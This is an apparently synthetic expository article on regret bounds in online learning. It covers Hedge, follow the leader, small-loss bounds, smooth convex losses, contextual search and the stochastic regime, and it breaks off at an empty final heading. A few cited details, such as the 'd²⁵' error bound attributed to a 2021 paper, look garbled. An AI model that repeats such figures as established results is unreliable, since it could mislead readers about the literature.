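# Easy loss sequences in online learning: regret below the worst case and what it implies for generalisation

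## Sequential prediction, regret and the worst case

Online learning is the part of machine-learning theory that studies how to make decisions in sequence as data arrive. In each round, a learner makes a choice, observes the resulting loss, and uses that information in the next round. Statistical learning theory usually assumes that the data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but online learning allows any sequence of losses, including one that an opponent has designed to harm the learner as much as possible. Theorists therefore speak of an adversary even when the losses come from a natural process such as the weather.

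In such a setting, a learner's total loss means little on its own, because losing 400 in 1,000 rounds may be excellent or dreadful depending on what was achievable. Theorists therefore compare the learner's total loss with that of the best single choice it could have repeated in every round, and call the difference regret. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to Leonard Savage in 1951 and its use in repeated games to Hannan in 1957.

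### Three protocols

Suppose someone consults K weather services every morning and must decide how much to trust each one. Once it is known whether it rained that day, each service receives a loss between 0 (a perfect forecast) and 1 (the worst possible). This is an example of the expert setting. In round t, the learner assigns a probability wₜ(k) to each action k (here, following service k), then sees the losses ℓₜ(k) of all K actions and incurs their weighted average, Σₖ wₜ(k) ℓₜ(k). This is the expected loss of following one service chosen at random with those probabilities.

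The learner must randomise. Suppose there are two actions and the learner picks one deterministically in each round. An adversary that can predict the pick gives it loss 1 and the other action loss 0, so the learner loses T over T rounds, while the better action loses at most T/2. Randomising prevents this, provided that the adversary must set the losses before the learner draws its action.

In the bandit setting, the learner picks one of the K actions and sees only that action's loss. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler learns nothing about machines they don't play. The learner therefore has to try some actions that look poor to find out whether they are.

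In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point xₜ from a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) instead of an action from a list. It then sees a convex loss function fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). For example, xₜ could be the coefficients of a linear formula that predicts tomorrow's share price from the prices of the past few days. The expert setting is a special case where the points are the probability vectors over K actions and every loss function is linear.

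### Regret and pseudo-regret

Write L(k) for the total loss of action k over all T rounds, and L* for the smallest of these totals. In the expert setting the two standard measures are

Regret = Σₜ Σₖ wₜ(k) ℓₜ(k) − minₖ L(k)

Pseudo-regret = E[Σₜ Σₖ wₜ(k) ℓₜ(k)] − minₖ E[L(k)]

where E is the expectation over whatever is random in the losses and in the learner. Regret compares the learner with the action that did best on the losses that actually occurred. In pseudo-regret the comparison is with the action that has the smallest expected total, whether or not it came out ahead.

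If the adversary fixes all the losses before the game begins, L(k) is a fixed number and expected regret equals pseudo-regret. With random losses the two can differ, because the expected value of the smallest of several random totals is at most the smallest of their expected values. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) use this inequality in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* to show that, for independent draws from one distribution, the best fixed choice in hindsight has an expected loss no greater than that of the choice with the smallest expected loss. Expected regret is therefore at least as large as pseudo-regret. For example, suppose that in a single round a fair coin decides which of two actions loses 1 and which loses 0. Each action has expected loss 1/2, so every learner has pseudo-regret 0, but one action always loses 0, so the expected regret is 1/2.

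### Follow the leader, and why it fails

The most natural rule, called follow the leader, is to play the action with the smallest total loss so far. It has no parameters, and it does very well when losses are independent and one action is better than the rest on average. Against an adversary, it can fail about as badly as any rule can. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two actions, where the losses start at (1/2, 0) and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

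| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Losses | Loss of follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | tie | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 and 0 | action 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1 | action 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/2 and 1 | action 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/2 and 2 | action 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Because of the half-unit loss in the first round, the two actions' total losses never tie again. The leader changes after every round, and the new leader is always the action that incurs the next round's loss. Over T rounds, follow the leader loses about T, while always playing either action loses about T/2. The regret is therefore about T/2, or roughly 500 in 1,000 rounds.

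### Hedge and its guarantee

The cure is to shift weight gradually. Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the 1990s, weights each action by the exponential of minus the learning rate η times its past total loss:

wₜ(k) = exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(k)) / Σⱼ exp(−η Lₜ₋₁(j))

where Lₜ₋₁(k) is the total of action k before round t. As η grows without limit, Hedge turns into follow the leader. As η shrinks to zero, the weights stay equal for ever and nothing is learnt.

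De Rooij and colleagues give a short proof of the worst-case bound, and many later results refine its steps. It replaces Hedge's loss hₜ in each round with a slightly smaller quantity, the mix loss:

mₜ = −(1/η) ln Σₖ wₜ(k) exp(−η ℓₜ(k))

The mix loss is useful because its sum over rounds telescopes. Let Wₜ be the sum over k of exp(−η Lₜ(k)), so that W₀ = K. Substituting the formula for the weights shows that the sum inside the logarithm equals Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁. When the mix losses are added over T rounds, every W cancels except the first and the last. The last is at least exp(−η L*), because the best action contributes that much to it, so the mix losses add up to at most L* + (ln K)/η.

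What remains is the difference hₜ − mₜ, which de Rooij and colleagues call the mixability gap. For losses between 0 and 1 a standard inequality of Hoeffding's bounds it by η/8 in every round. Adding the two parts gives

Regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

As η increases, the first term falls and the second rises. They are equal at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound is √(T ln K / 2). Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 59 for two actions and 107 for ten. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions because it depends on K only through ln K.

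On the alternating sequence above, with T = 1,000, this learning rate is about 0.074. Hedge then puts just under 51 per cent of its weight on the wrong action in each round after the first. Its regret is a little under 10, compared with 500 for follow the leader, and its guaranteed upper bound is 18.6.

The tuning requires knowing T in advance. The doubling trick avoids this by restarting the algorithm with a new learning rate each time the number of rounds doubles. A smoother alternative is to lower the rate gradually. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), setting ηₜ = 2√(ln K / t) gives expected regret of at most √(T ln K) for every T, whereas the guarantee for the doubling trick is up to 2.4 times as large.

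### Convex losses, smoothness and curvature

The follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm extends the same idea to general convex losses. In each round it picks the point that minimises past total loss plus a penalty ψ(x)/η, which keeps the choice from changing sharply between rounds. The algorithm is Hedge when the points are probability vectors and ψ(x) = Σₖ x(k) ln x(k).

Online gradient descent requires less computation. It steps from the current point against the gradient of the latest loss, to xₜ − η∇fₜ(xₜ), and if that point is outside the permitted set, it moves to the nearest point in the set. Let D be the diameter of the set and G the largest length of a gradient. Each step changes the squared distance to any fixed point u by at most −2η(fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u)) + η²G². Summing over the T rounds bounds the regret by D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the best η gives a bound of DG√T.

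Three properties of a loss function f matter for what regret is possible:

- f is s-smooth if its gradient changes by at most s times the distance moved: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ s‖x − y‖.
- f is μ-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents at least quadratically: f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².
- f is α-exp-concave if exp(−αf) is a concave function. For a twice-differentiable f this amounts to a minimum of curvature in the direction of the gradient, and perhaps none in other directions.

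The squared distance to a target has all three properties on a bounded set. The logistic loss, common in classification, is smooth, and it is also exp-concave for a linear predictor with bounded coefficients. It is not strongly convex in more than one dimension, because the loss on a single example curves in only one direction.

Curvature lowers regret on every sequence. With strongly convex losses and a step size that falls like 1/t, online gradient descent has regret of at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2μ). In Orabona's introductory example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. For this game at T = 10,000, the bound is about 10, while the general bound DG√T is 200. Even follow the leader has logarithmic regret here. It guesses the average of the numbers so far, and one more number can move an average of t numbers only by about 1/t, whereas one more round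 of the alternating sequence switched the leader from one action to the other. The logarithmic rate, first proved in 2006, cannot be improved for this game. For exp-concave losses in d dimensions, the 2026 edition of Orabona's book shows that the online Newton step has regret of order d ln T.

Smoothness alone does not improve worst-case regret, because linear functions are perfectly smooth and linear losses can force regret of order √T. Losses in the expert setting are linear and have no curvature to exploit, so any improvement there has to come from the data.

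### Why no learner beats √T in general

The proof needs only two actions and a fair coin. In each round, heads gives the actions losses (1, 0) and tails gives (0, 1). The learner must fix its weights before the toss. If it puts weight w on the first action, its expected loss is w/2 + (1 − w)/2 = 1/2 for any w, even one chosen using past rounds. Every learner's expected loss over T rounds is therefore T/2.

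The better action in hindsight does better than that, purely by luck. If N tosses come up heads, the two actions lose N and T − N, and the smaller of these is T/2 − |N − T/2|. So the expected regret is the average distance of the number of heads from its mean. For an even number of rounds this distance is exactly T/2 times the probability of an even split, and that probability is close to √(2/(πT)) for large T. Multiplying gives

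Expected regret ≈ √(T/(2π))

or about 40 at T = 10,000. Since 40 is an average over all coin sequences, at least one particular sequence costs the learner that much. An adversary that knows the algorithm could find it and use it without tossing any coins.

The upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret are close. Cover proved in 1965 that for two actions and large T the smallest achievable worst-case regret is √(T/(2π)), and gave an algorithm that achieves it, so Hedge's guarantee of 59 is almost 50% too high. In Orabona's 2026 edition, the smallest achievable worst-case regret for K actions is √(T ln K / 2), up to a factor that tends to 1 as K and T both grow, so the leading term of the Hedge bound cannot be improved for general K. In online convex optimisation, a similar coin-flip argument shows that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least 0.35·DG√T on any bounded set, so only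 the constant in the bound for online gradient descent can be improved, not the rate.

The hard sequence in this proof consists of independent draws from a single distribution, so data can be hard without an adversary choosing it. Abernethy and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for convex losses on a compact set, the best learner's worst-case regret equals the most regret that a random process can cause a player who knows its probabilities in advance and responds optimally.

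Some random processes are easy. Abernethy and colleagues consider one in which the target in round t falls at random in a narrow interval that moves steadily from 0 to 1. A player who knows where the interval is loses almost nothing, while any fixed guess does poorly, so the player's regret is negative and proportional to T. The fair coin is hard because past tosses carry no information about the next one and because the two actions have the same expected loss, which means the gap Δ used for independent losses is zero. Every learner therefore has zero pseudo-regret on the coin, and follow the leader has the same expected regret as Hedge, even though it does very badly on the alternating sequence.

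### What counts as an easy sequence

A lower bound of order √T concerns the worst sequence, and many sequences are easier. As Orabona points out, an algorithm can exploit an adversary that plays suboptimally without contradicting the lower bound. Theorists look for a measurable quantity Q, a property of the losses or of the process that generates them, that can be much smaller than T and can replace T in the bound. A sequence is easy if its Q is small. The algorithm must achieve the improved bound without knowing Q beforehand, and must keep a guarantee of order √T on sequences where Q is large.

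For online gradient descent, Orabona sets the step size in each round from the lengths of the gradients so far, and obtains regret of at most D√(2Q), where Q is the sum of the squared gradient lengths over all rounds. In the worst case, every gradient has length G, and this bound is only √2 times the one for the best fixed step size. The bound can be far lower if most gradients are short, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance that they will be.

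Worst-case tuning fails to exploit such opportunities, as de Rooij and colleagues show with a second sequence. It starts with (1, 0) twice and then alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), as in the sequence on which follow the leader did badly. Because of this opening, the second action leads after every round. Follow the leader has regret 1/2 however long the game lasts, all of it from the tie at the start. Hedge with the worst-case learning rate keeps nearly half its weight on the worse action, and its regret is about 10 over 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, with the rate tuned to that horizon, its regret would be about 295.

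Running both algorithms and letting a second copy of Hedge choose between them does not guarantee follow the leader's small regret, because the second copy has regret of its own. When follow the leader and the cautious algorithm both lose about T/2, the guarantee for choosing between them is again of order √T, which can far exceed that small regret. De Rooij and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that alternates between the two modes and tracks the extra loss from each so far. Its regret is within a constant factor of follow the leader's, and its worst-case bound is still of order √T.

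This line of research took its name from two workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Learning Faster From Easy Data*, held in 2013, noted that simple heuristics such as follow the leader often learn faster in practice than worst-case theory predicts. It called easy data a "so-far elusive" concept and asked whether the existing criteria, based on variances, mixability gaps or the success of follow the leader, had anything in common. By the time of *Learning Faster from Easy Data II* in 2015, the list of easy cases had grown to include low noise, curvature in the observed losses, and sequences in which the leading action changes rarely and only among a few actions. The second workshop also asked what, if anything, an algorithm must give up to be able to adapt, a question that a worst-case bound cannot answer.

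## When the best action has a small total loss

Suppose that K weather services each forecast "rain" or "dry" every day, and that one of them, unknown to the learner, is never wrong. The learner can discard each service at its first error and predict what most of the remaining services predict. Whenever this majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining services. The perfect service always stays, so this halving argument shows that the learner makes at most log₂ K mistakes over any number of days, or at most 6 when K = 100. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee when K is a power of two. If the services' forecasts over log₂ K days cover every possible sequence of wet and dry days, an adversary can make the learner wrong on each of those days and still leave one service perfect.

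The learner can lower its expected number of mistakes by following a service chosen at random from those that remain. If a fraction p of them err in a round, the expected loss is p, and the number remaining is multiplied by 1 − p, which is at most e⁻ᵖ. At least one service remains at the end, so the total expected loss is at most ln K, or 4.6 for 100 services. An adversary can force almost as much loss by making one randomly chosen remaining service err each round, along with every service that has already erred. When m services remain, any learner's expected loss in that round is at least 1/m, so the total for 100 services is at least 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2, or about 4.2.

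The halving rule performs poorly when the best service is very good but not perfect. If the best service errs 50 times, the learner will eventually discard every service and have to start again. The learner can make 7 mistakes in each full cycle, and there can be 50 full cycles followed by a partial one, so the rule guarantees at most 356 mistakes. That is 306 more than the best service makes, and twice the regret that Hedge guarantees over 10,000 rounds on any sequence.

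### Hedge when losses are rare

Hedge reduces a service's weight after an error instead of discarding it, and a small change to its worst-case proof gives a bound that depends on L*. The original proof bounds the difference between Hedge's loss hₜ and the mix loss mₜ by η/8 in every round, even when every loss is zero. A bound proportional to hₜ is better when losses are rare.

To get one, note that exp(−ηx) is a convex function of x, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

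exp(−η ℓₜ(k)) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η)) ℓₜ(k)

Averaging over the weights gives Σₖ wₜ(k) exp(−η ℓₜ(k)) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−η)) hₜ, and the right side is at most exp(−(1 − e^(−η)) hₜ). Taking logarithms and dividing by −η gives mₜ ≥ (1 − e^(−η)) hₜ/η. Since the mix losses add up to at most L* + (ln K)/η, summing over the rounds yields

Hedge's total loss ≤ (η L* + ln K) / (1 − e^(−η))

With η = ln(1 + √(2 ln K / L*)), this simplifies to

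Regret ≤ √(2 L* ln K) + ln K

This bound does not depend on the number of rounds. When L* = 0, the learning rate is infinite, Hedge chooses uniformly at random among the actions with no loss so far, and the bound is the ln K found above.

With K = 100, T = 10,000 and L* = 50, the regret bound is 21.5 + 4.6, or about 26, while the worst-case bound √(T ln K / 2) is about 152. The learning rate is 0.36 instead of 0.06, so an error multiplies a service's weight by 0.70 instead of 0.94. The learner can cut the weight this sharply because good services rarely err, which makes a single error strong evidence that a service is not one of them.

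Bounds of this form date from the 1990s, and only their constants can be improved. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that even a learner told in advance that L* is at most b has worst-case regret of order ln K + √(b ln K). In the construction for the second term, exactly one action loses 1 in each round. That action is drawn almost uniformly at random, but one secret action is slightly less likely to be drawn than the others. Over n rounds the K actions lose n in total, so the best of them always loses at most n/K. The learner sees too little evidence to identify the secret action reliably, so its regret is about as large as the loss it would have avoided by knowing that action.

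### Choosing the learning rate without knowing L*

The best learning rate depends on L*, which the learner doesn't know until the game is over. In the expert setting, though, the learner sees every action's loss and can track the smallest total loss so far, so it can use a version of the doubling trick. It starts with a budget b = ln K and runs Hedge with the rate that suits L* = b. Once the best action's loss since the start of the run exceeds b, the learner quadruples b and restarts.

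A run with budget b has regret of at most about √(2b ln K) + ln K against the best action of that run. These bounds roughly double from one run to the next, so their sum is only a constant factor larger than the last. The sum also bounds the regret of the whole game, because the total losses of the best action in each run add up to no more than L*. In the example, the budgets are 4.6, 18.4 and 73.7, the third run lasts to the end, and the regret bound is about 60. Not knowing L* more than doubles the bound, but it is still well under half of 152. Here too, the learner can instead lower η gradually as the best action's total loss rises.

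### Smooth convex losses

For convex losses, smoothness plays the part that the straight line played for Hedge: it makes the cost of a round proportional to the loss in that round. Let f be an s-smooth function that is nonnegative on the whole space. Smoothness limits how fast f can rise above its tangent:

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (s/2)‖y − x‖²

At the point y = x − ∇f(x)/s, the right side equals f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2s). Since f(y) cannot be negative,

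‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2s f(x)

A function with a steep slope where its value is low would fall below zero a little further on, unless its slope changed faster than smoothness allows. The squared error (x − y)² has s = 2 and slope 2(x − y), so for this function the two sides are equal.

Online gradient descent with a step size set from past gradients has regret of at most D√(2Q), where Q is the sum of the squared gradient lengths. By the inequality above, Q is at most 2s times the learner's total loss. That loss is L* plus the regret, which we write as R, so

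R ≤ 2D√(s(L* + R))

The regret now appears on both sides. Squaring gives a quadratic inequality in R, and solving it gives

R ≤ 4sD² + 2D√(sL*)

This is the first example of a self-bounding argument, a proof in which the upper bound on regret contains the regret itself. It works because R appears under a square root on the right, so a very large R would make the left side exceed the right and violate the inequality.

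Suppose the learner fits a linear formula a·x to targets between −1 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The feature vector a has length at most 1, and the coefficient vector x lies in the unit ball, so D = 2, s = 2 and no gradient is longer than G = 4. With L* = 50 and T = 10,000, the new bound is 32 + 40 = 72, compared with 800 for the general bound DG√T. The new bound does not depend on the number of coefficients d, unlike the online Newton step's bound, which grows with d ln T.

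Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari obtained small-loss bounds for smooth losses in 2010. *On Lipschitz Continuity and Smoothness of Loss Functions in Learning to Rank* (2014) repeats the derivation with a fixed step size and points out that this has a serious defect, because the right step size depends on the best predictor's loss, which is rarely known. Setting the step size from past gradients removes the need to know that loss.

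### Gradients at the best decision

*Small Gradient Norm Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Gao, He and Udell, 2026) tightens the bound for smooth losses by replacing L* with G*, the sum over rounds of ‖∇fₜ(x*)‖², where x* is the best fixed point in hindsight. G* is at most 2sL*, by the inequality of the last section applied at x*, and can be much smaller.

The learner never sees the gradients at x*. They enter through a property of functions that are convex and smooth on the whole space:

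f(x*) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x* − x) + ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x*)‖²/(2s)

Ordinary convexity gives the same inequality without the last term, and the usual regret proof uses only that weaker form. Keeping the term lowers the bound from D√(2Q) to D√(2Q) − z²/(2s), where z² is the sum of squared distances between the gradients at the learner's points and those at x*. By the triangle inequality, √Q is at most √G* + z. The terms that contain z are therefore at most √2·Dz − z²/(2s), which never exceeds sD², so

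Regret ≤ D√(2G*) + sD²

This bound is an improvement even when stated in terms of L*. Substituting 2sL* for G* gives sD² + 2D√(sL*), which lowers the guarantee in the regression example from 72 to 48.

The gain is larger for losses that flatten out near their minimum. For the logistic loss with feature vectors of length 1, the squared gradient is at most the square of the loss, so a loss of 0.01 contributes at most 0.0001 to G*. Gao and colleagues also construct a sequence of shrinking quadratic losses for which L* grows like T^(2/3) and G* only like T^(1/3). They ran an adaptive form of gradient descent on small synthetic problems (two-dimensional regression with fourth-power loss and logistic regression) for up to 10,000 rounds. The bound based on G* was often much closer to the measured regret, in places by several orders of magnitude. For linear losses, the gradient is the same everywhere,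 so G* equals Q and offers nothing new.

### Measuring losses from each round's minimum

L* depends on where zero lies. If every action loses an extra half unit in every round, L* rises by T/2 although the game has not changed. A natural repair is to count only what the best fixed choice loses above the smallest loss available in the same round. Write S* for this shifted total:

S* = minᵤ Σₜ (fₜ(u) − min_w fₜ(w))

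where u and w range over the permitted set. For Hedge the repair costs nothing. Subtracting the same number from every action's loss in a round changes neither the weights nor the regret, so S* can replace L* in the bound.

Smooth losses are harder, because the gradient inequality requires f to be nonnegative outside the permitted set as well as inside. For example, the function (w + 1)² has minimum 1 on the set [0, 1], and subtracting 1 gives a function that is negative at w = −1. Gao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of order sD² + D√(sS*) on every sequence of smooth losses. A bound in terms of S* must therefore scale with something other than smoothness.

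For linear losses on a ball, Mayo (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on $\ell_p$ Balls*, obtains one. The learner picks a point x in the unit ball, sees a loss vector g of length at most 1, and incurs x·g, which may be negative. The best point for a single round lies directly opposite g and has loss −‖g‖, so

S* = Σₜ ‖gₜ‖ − ‖Σₜ gₜ‖

This total, S*, measures how much the loss vectors cancel one another. If they all point the same way, S* is zero, though Q may be as large as T.

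The leader in this game is the point of the sphere opposite the sum of past loss vectors. Mayo's basic algorithm starts by playing the leader shrunk towards the centre by a factor 1 − exp(−‖sum‖/β), where β sets the strength of the regularisation. On the Euclidean ball, the cost of instability in a round is at most 5/(2β) times the learner's own shifted loss in that round. The learner's total shifted loss is S* plus the regret, so for a fixed β

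R ≤ β + 5(S* + R)/(2β)

and the self-bounding argument applies again. With a suitable β the regret is of order 1 + √S*, without any dependence on the dimension. The algorithm does not know S*, but it does know its own shifted loss, and tunes β from that. Mayo gives matching lower bounds and extends the result to balls in other ℓp norms with p ≥ 2, where the best possible rate depends on p and in some cases on the dimension.

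On some sequences where follow the leader has regret 1, shrinking the leader gives regret of at least √T/16. Mayo therefore adds a second version that alternates between the two methods, much as de Rooij and colleagues did with Hedge. This version keeps a bound of order 1 + √S* and never has more than twice the regret of follow the leader.

Regret bounds for linear losses often extend to convex losses, because replacing each loss with its tangent at the learner's point never decreases the regret. But the replacement may also increase S*. For example, if every loss is |w| on [−1, 1], the point 0 is best in every round and S* is zero. If the learner plays a point just to the right of 0, the tangent is w, whose minimum is −1, so the point 0 now has a shifted loss of 1.

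Sakaue gets round this with an algorithm for arbitrary convex losses on a bounded set, smooth or not, which needs only one gradient (or subgradient, at a kink) per round. On the Euclidean unit ball with gradients of length at most 1, its regret is of order

√d + d^(1/4) √S*

and on the set of probability vectors over K actions it is of order ln K + √(S* ln K), the same as Hedge's. Both are the best possible up to a constant factor, although Mayo's bound shows that linear losses on the ball do not require the dependence on d.

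The algorithm resembles the online Newton step, which adds curvature to its penalty in the direction of each gradient it observes. That accumulated curvature is what leaves a ln T in the regret of the online Newton step. Sakaue's algorithm removes a piece of curvature once the current point has moved far enough in the corresponding direction, an idea that Gupta and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026 for a related problem. For a fixed parameter ε between 0 and 1, the regret is then at most

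20⌈√d⌉/ε + 2εS*

where ⌈√d⌉ is √d rounded up. The best ε depends on S*, so the final algorithm runs copies with ε = 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, starting a new one each time the number of rounds doubles, and mixes their choices.

In 100 dimensions with S* = 0 and ε = 1, the bound is 200 for a game of any length. The ordinary bound for gradient descent on the same ball is 2√T, which is below 200 for games shorter than 10,000 rounds. For smooth losses that are nonnegative everywhere, the older bound may also be smaller, because it does not depend on d.

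### Contextual search with unreliable answers

Sakaue's main application is contextual search, a problem that grew out of online pricing, where a seller learns only whether a buyer accepted the price. An unknown vector u in the unit ball determines the value φ·u of an item with features φ. In each round the learner sees φ, guesses the value, and receives one bit indicating whether the guess was too high or too low. The bit is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, so it is always correct when κ = 1 but may be barely better than a coin flip when κ is near 0. The learner tries to keep the total absolute error of its guesses small.

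The learner keeps an estimate w of u, guesses φ·w, and treats the answer as a linear loss, which is φ·w if the answer was "too high" and −φ·w if it was "too low". The learner's loss is higher than u's by the absolute error of the guess when the answer is correct, and lower by the same amount when the answer is wrong. The expected regret against u is therefore at least κE, where E is the expected total error.

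The proof of Sakaue's theorem gives slightly more than a bound in S*. It bounds the regret against u by order √d + d^(1/4)√N, where N counts only the amounts by which the tangent losses favour the learner over u. In contextual search these amounts come from wrong answers alone, and their expected sum is at most E. Hence, for some constant c,

κE ≤ c(√d + d^(1/4) √E)

Solving for E gives a bound of order √d/κ² on the total error over an unlimited number of rounds, and the learner does not need to know κ. If 40% of the answers are wrong, κ is 0.2 and the bound is 25 times what it would be if every answer were correct.

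In the proof of the lower bound, each coordinate of u is 1/√d or −1/√d at random, and the learner is asked about one coordinate at a time, for about 1/(16κ²) rounds each. These unreliable answers are too few to determine the sign with confidence, so the average error per round is of order 1/√d. Over all d coordinates, the errors add up to order √d/κ². In 2021, Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider bounded the total error for fixed κ by a multiple of d²⁵ and asked for an efficient algorithm whose bound was polynomial in d and independent of T, which Sakaue's algorithm provides.

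### Losses in random order

Another way to avoid assuming smoothness is to weaken the adversary. *From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model* (Sakaue and Yoshida, 2026) lets an adversary choose all the losses but presents them in uniformly random order. The learner runs an ordinary offline approximation algorithm on the data so far and plays the result in the next round.

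This works if deleting a random data point rarely changes the algorithm's output. An algorithm that guarantees a loss within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum usually becomes less stable as ε shrinks. If its instability grows like 1/ε^q, balancing εL* against 1/ε^q gives regret of order L*^(q/(q+1)), up to logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants. For q = 1 this is the familiar √L*, and for q = 3 it is L*^(3/4). The learner doesn't need to know L* because it can choose ε in each round from the best action's total loss on the data so far.

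The method covers k-means clustering and low-rank matrix approximation, whose losses are not convex in the usual formulation. The random order turned out to be unnecessary for two other applications, linear regression with absolute error and submodular minimisation, which involves choosing a subset of a finite collection. For the regression problem, Sakaue and Yoshida obtained a bound of d + d^(1/4) L*^(3/4) up to logarithmic factors. Sakaue later obtained d + √(dL*) for losses in any order, and made a similar improvement for submodular minimisation.

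### Limited feedback and constant error rates

Small-loss bounds still hold when the learner sees less of the losses, but they are weaker by an amount that depends on the dimension or the number of actions. For convex losses in d dimensions, when the learner sees the loss at only two points per round, *Improved Dimension Dependence for Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Variations* (2026) gives regret of order √(dL*) + d.

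The main limitation under any feedback is that L* must be small. If the best of 100 services errs on 5% of days, L* is T/20, and Hedge's bound is about 73 after 10,000 rounds and 683 after a million. Both figures are a little under half the worst-case bound, but Hedge's bound still grows at the same rate, √T. At an error rate of 25%, it is no better than the worst-case bound.

A sequence on which the best action has a large total loss may still be easy. Suppose the best service errs on 30% of days, independently from day to day, and every other service on 50%. After several hundred days, a learner can identify the best service with high probability, and following it from then on adds almost no expected regret. The small-loss bound nevertheless keeps growing, because it depends on the best service's total loss, L*, and not on how much worse the other services are. Second-order bounds take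 that gap into account because they depend on squared differences between losses.

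## When losses are independent and one action is best by a clear margin

Suppose each round's losses, all between 0 and 1, are drawn independently of other rounds from one fixed distribution, as with the weather services that err on 30% and 50% of days. Losses within a round may depend on one another, for example if several services use the same satellite data. Let Δₖ be the expected loss of action k minus that of the best action, and let the gap Δ be the smallest positive Δₖ. For the weather services, Δ is 0.2.

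The learner chooses its weights before it sees the losses, so its pseudo-regret is

Pseudo-regret = Σₜ Σₖ Δₖ E[wₜ(k)]

This stays bounded for ever if the expected weight on worse actions shrinks fast enough to have a finite sum over all rounds.

### Follow the leader on random losses

After n rounds, a worse action k trails the best one by nΔₖ on average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it is level or ahead by exp(−nΔₖ²/2), so follow the leader picks a worse action with probability at most (K − 1) exp(−nΔ²/2). This bound is above 1, and therefore useless, for the first 2 ln(K − 1)/Δ² rounds, and then it falls exponentially. If every worse action has the same gap, adding up the rounds gives

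Pseudo-regret ≤ (2 ln(K − 1) + 2)/Δ + Δ

for every T. With K = 10 and Δ = 0.1 this is about 64. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on combining macroeconomic forecasts, gives the same order, (ln K)/Δ, for unequal gaps, and order √(T ln K) when there is no gap at all.

The result also follows from counting leader changes. When the leader stays the same in a round, follow the leader's loss equals the increase in the smallest total loss, so its regret does not grow. A change of leader adds at most 1 to the regret, so regret on any sequence is at most the number of leader changes, as de Rooij and colleagues point out. With a gap, that number is finite with probability 1, whereas on the alternating sequence the leader changed in every round.

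Kotłowski proved that when each action succeeds or fails with a fixed unknown probability, no algorithm has smaller regret than follow the leader under the least favourable probabilities. *An Application of Online Learning to Spacecraft Memory Dump Optimization* (2022) cites this theorem as the reason for using follow the leader to choose timings for a spacecraft's data transfers.

Expected regret exceeds pseudo-regret by an amount that does not depend on the algorithm. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) bounds this difference by (ln K + 1)/Δ for every T. In the example, this bound is 33.

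### Hedge with a decreasing learning rate

Follow the leader has no useful guarantee against an adversary, so theorists looked for algorithms that have one and still achieve constant regret when one action is clearly best. In *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014), Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven showed that any algorithm with a certain second-order bound does both. These algorithms set their learning rates from the observed losses or use more elaborate weights.

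Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, proved that ordinary Hedge needs no such refinement. With the learning rate ηₜ = 2√(ln K / t), whose worst-case bound is √(T ln K), and at least three actions, it satisfies

Pseudo-regret ≤ (4 ln K + 25)/Δ

for every T. The learner needs to know neither Δ nor T, nor even that the losses are random.

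The proof splits the game into two phases at round t₀ = 8(ln K)/Δ², rounded up. In the first phase, noise can make a worse action look best. The worst-case bound limits the regret of this phase to √(t₀ ln K), which is at most 4(ln K)/Δ.

After n ≥ t₀ rounds, a worse action k can still have weight for two reasons:

- It may have been lucky, and trail the best action by less than nΔₖ/2, half the expected amount. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−nΔₖ²/8).
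- It may trail by at least nΔₖ/2, but Hedge always leaves some weight on every action. In this case the weight is at most exp(−Δₖ√(n ln K / 2)).

Multiplying each term by Δₖ and adding up the actions gives the expected excess loss in the next round. At this stage the products are largest when Δₖ = Δ, so the sum is at most K times their value there. By round t₀, the first exponential has fallen to 1/K, which cancels the factor K. Half of the exponent in the second does the same. What remains is at most

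Δ exp(−(n − t₀)Δ²/8) + Δ exp(−Δ√(n/8))

Summed over all later rounds, the first term is at most Δ + 8/Δ and the second is at most 16/Δ, so the second phase adds at most 25/Δ to the regret. Using the worst-case bound for the noisy phase keeps the dependence on K logarithmic, whereas summing the exponentials for each action from the first round would give a bound proportional to K/Δ.

The argument works for every Δ because Hedge begins to concentrate its weight on the best action at about the time when the evidence becomes reliable. The noise stops mattering after about (ln K)/Δ² rounds. Hedge begins to concentrate its weight when the learning rate times the best action's lead exceeds ln K. With a learning rate of about √(ln K / t) and a lead of about Δt after t rounds, that product is Δ√(t ln K), which passes ln K at t = (ln K)/Δ².

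### How large the constants are

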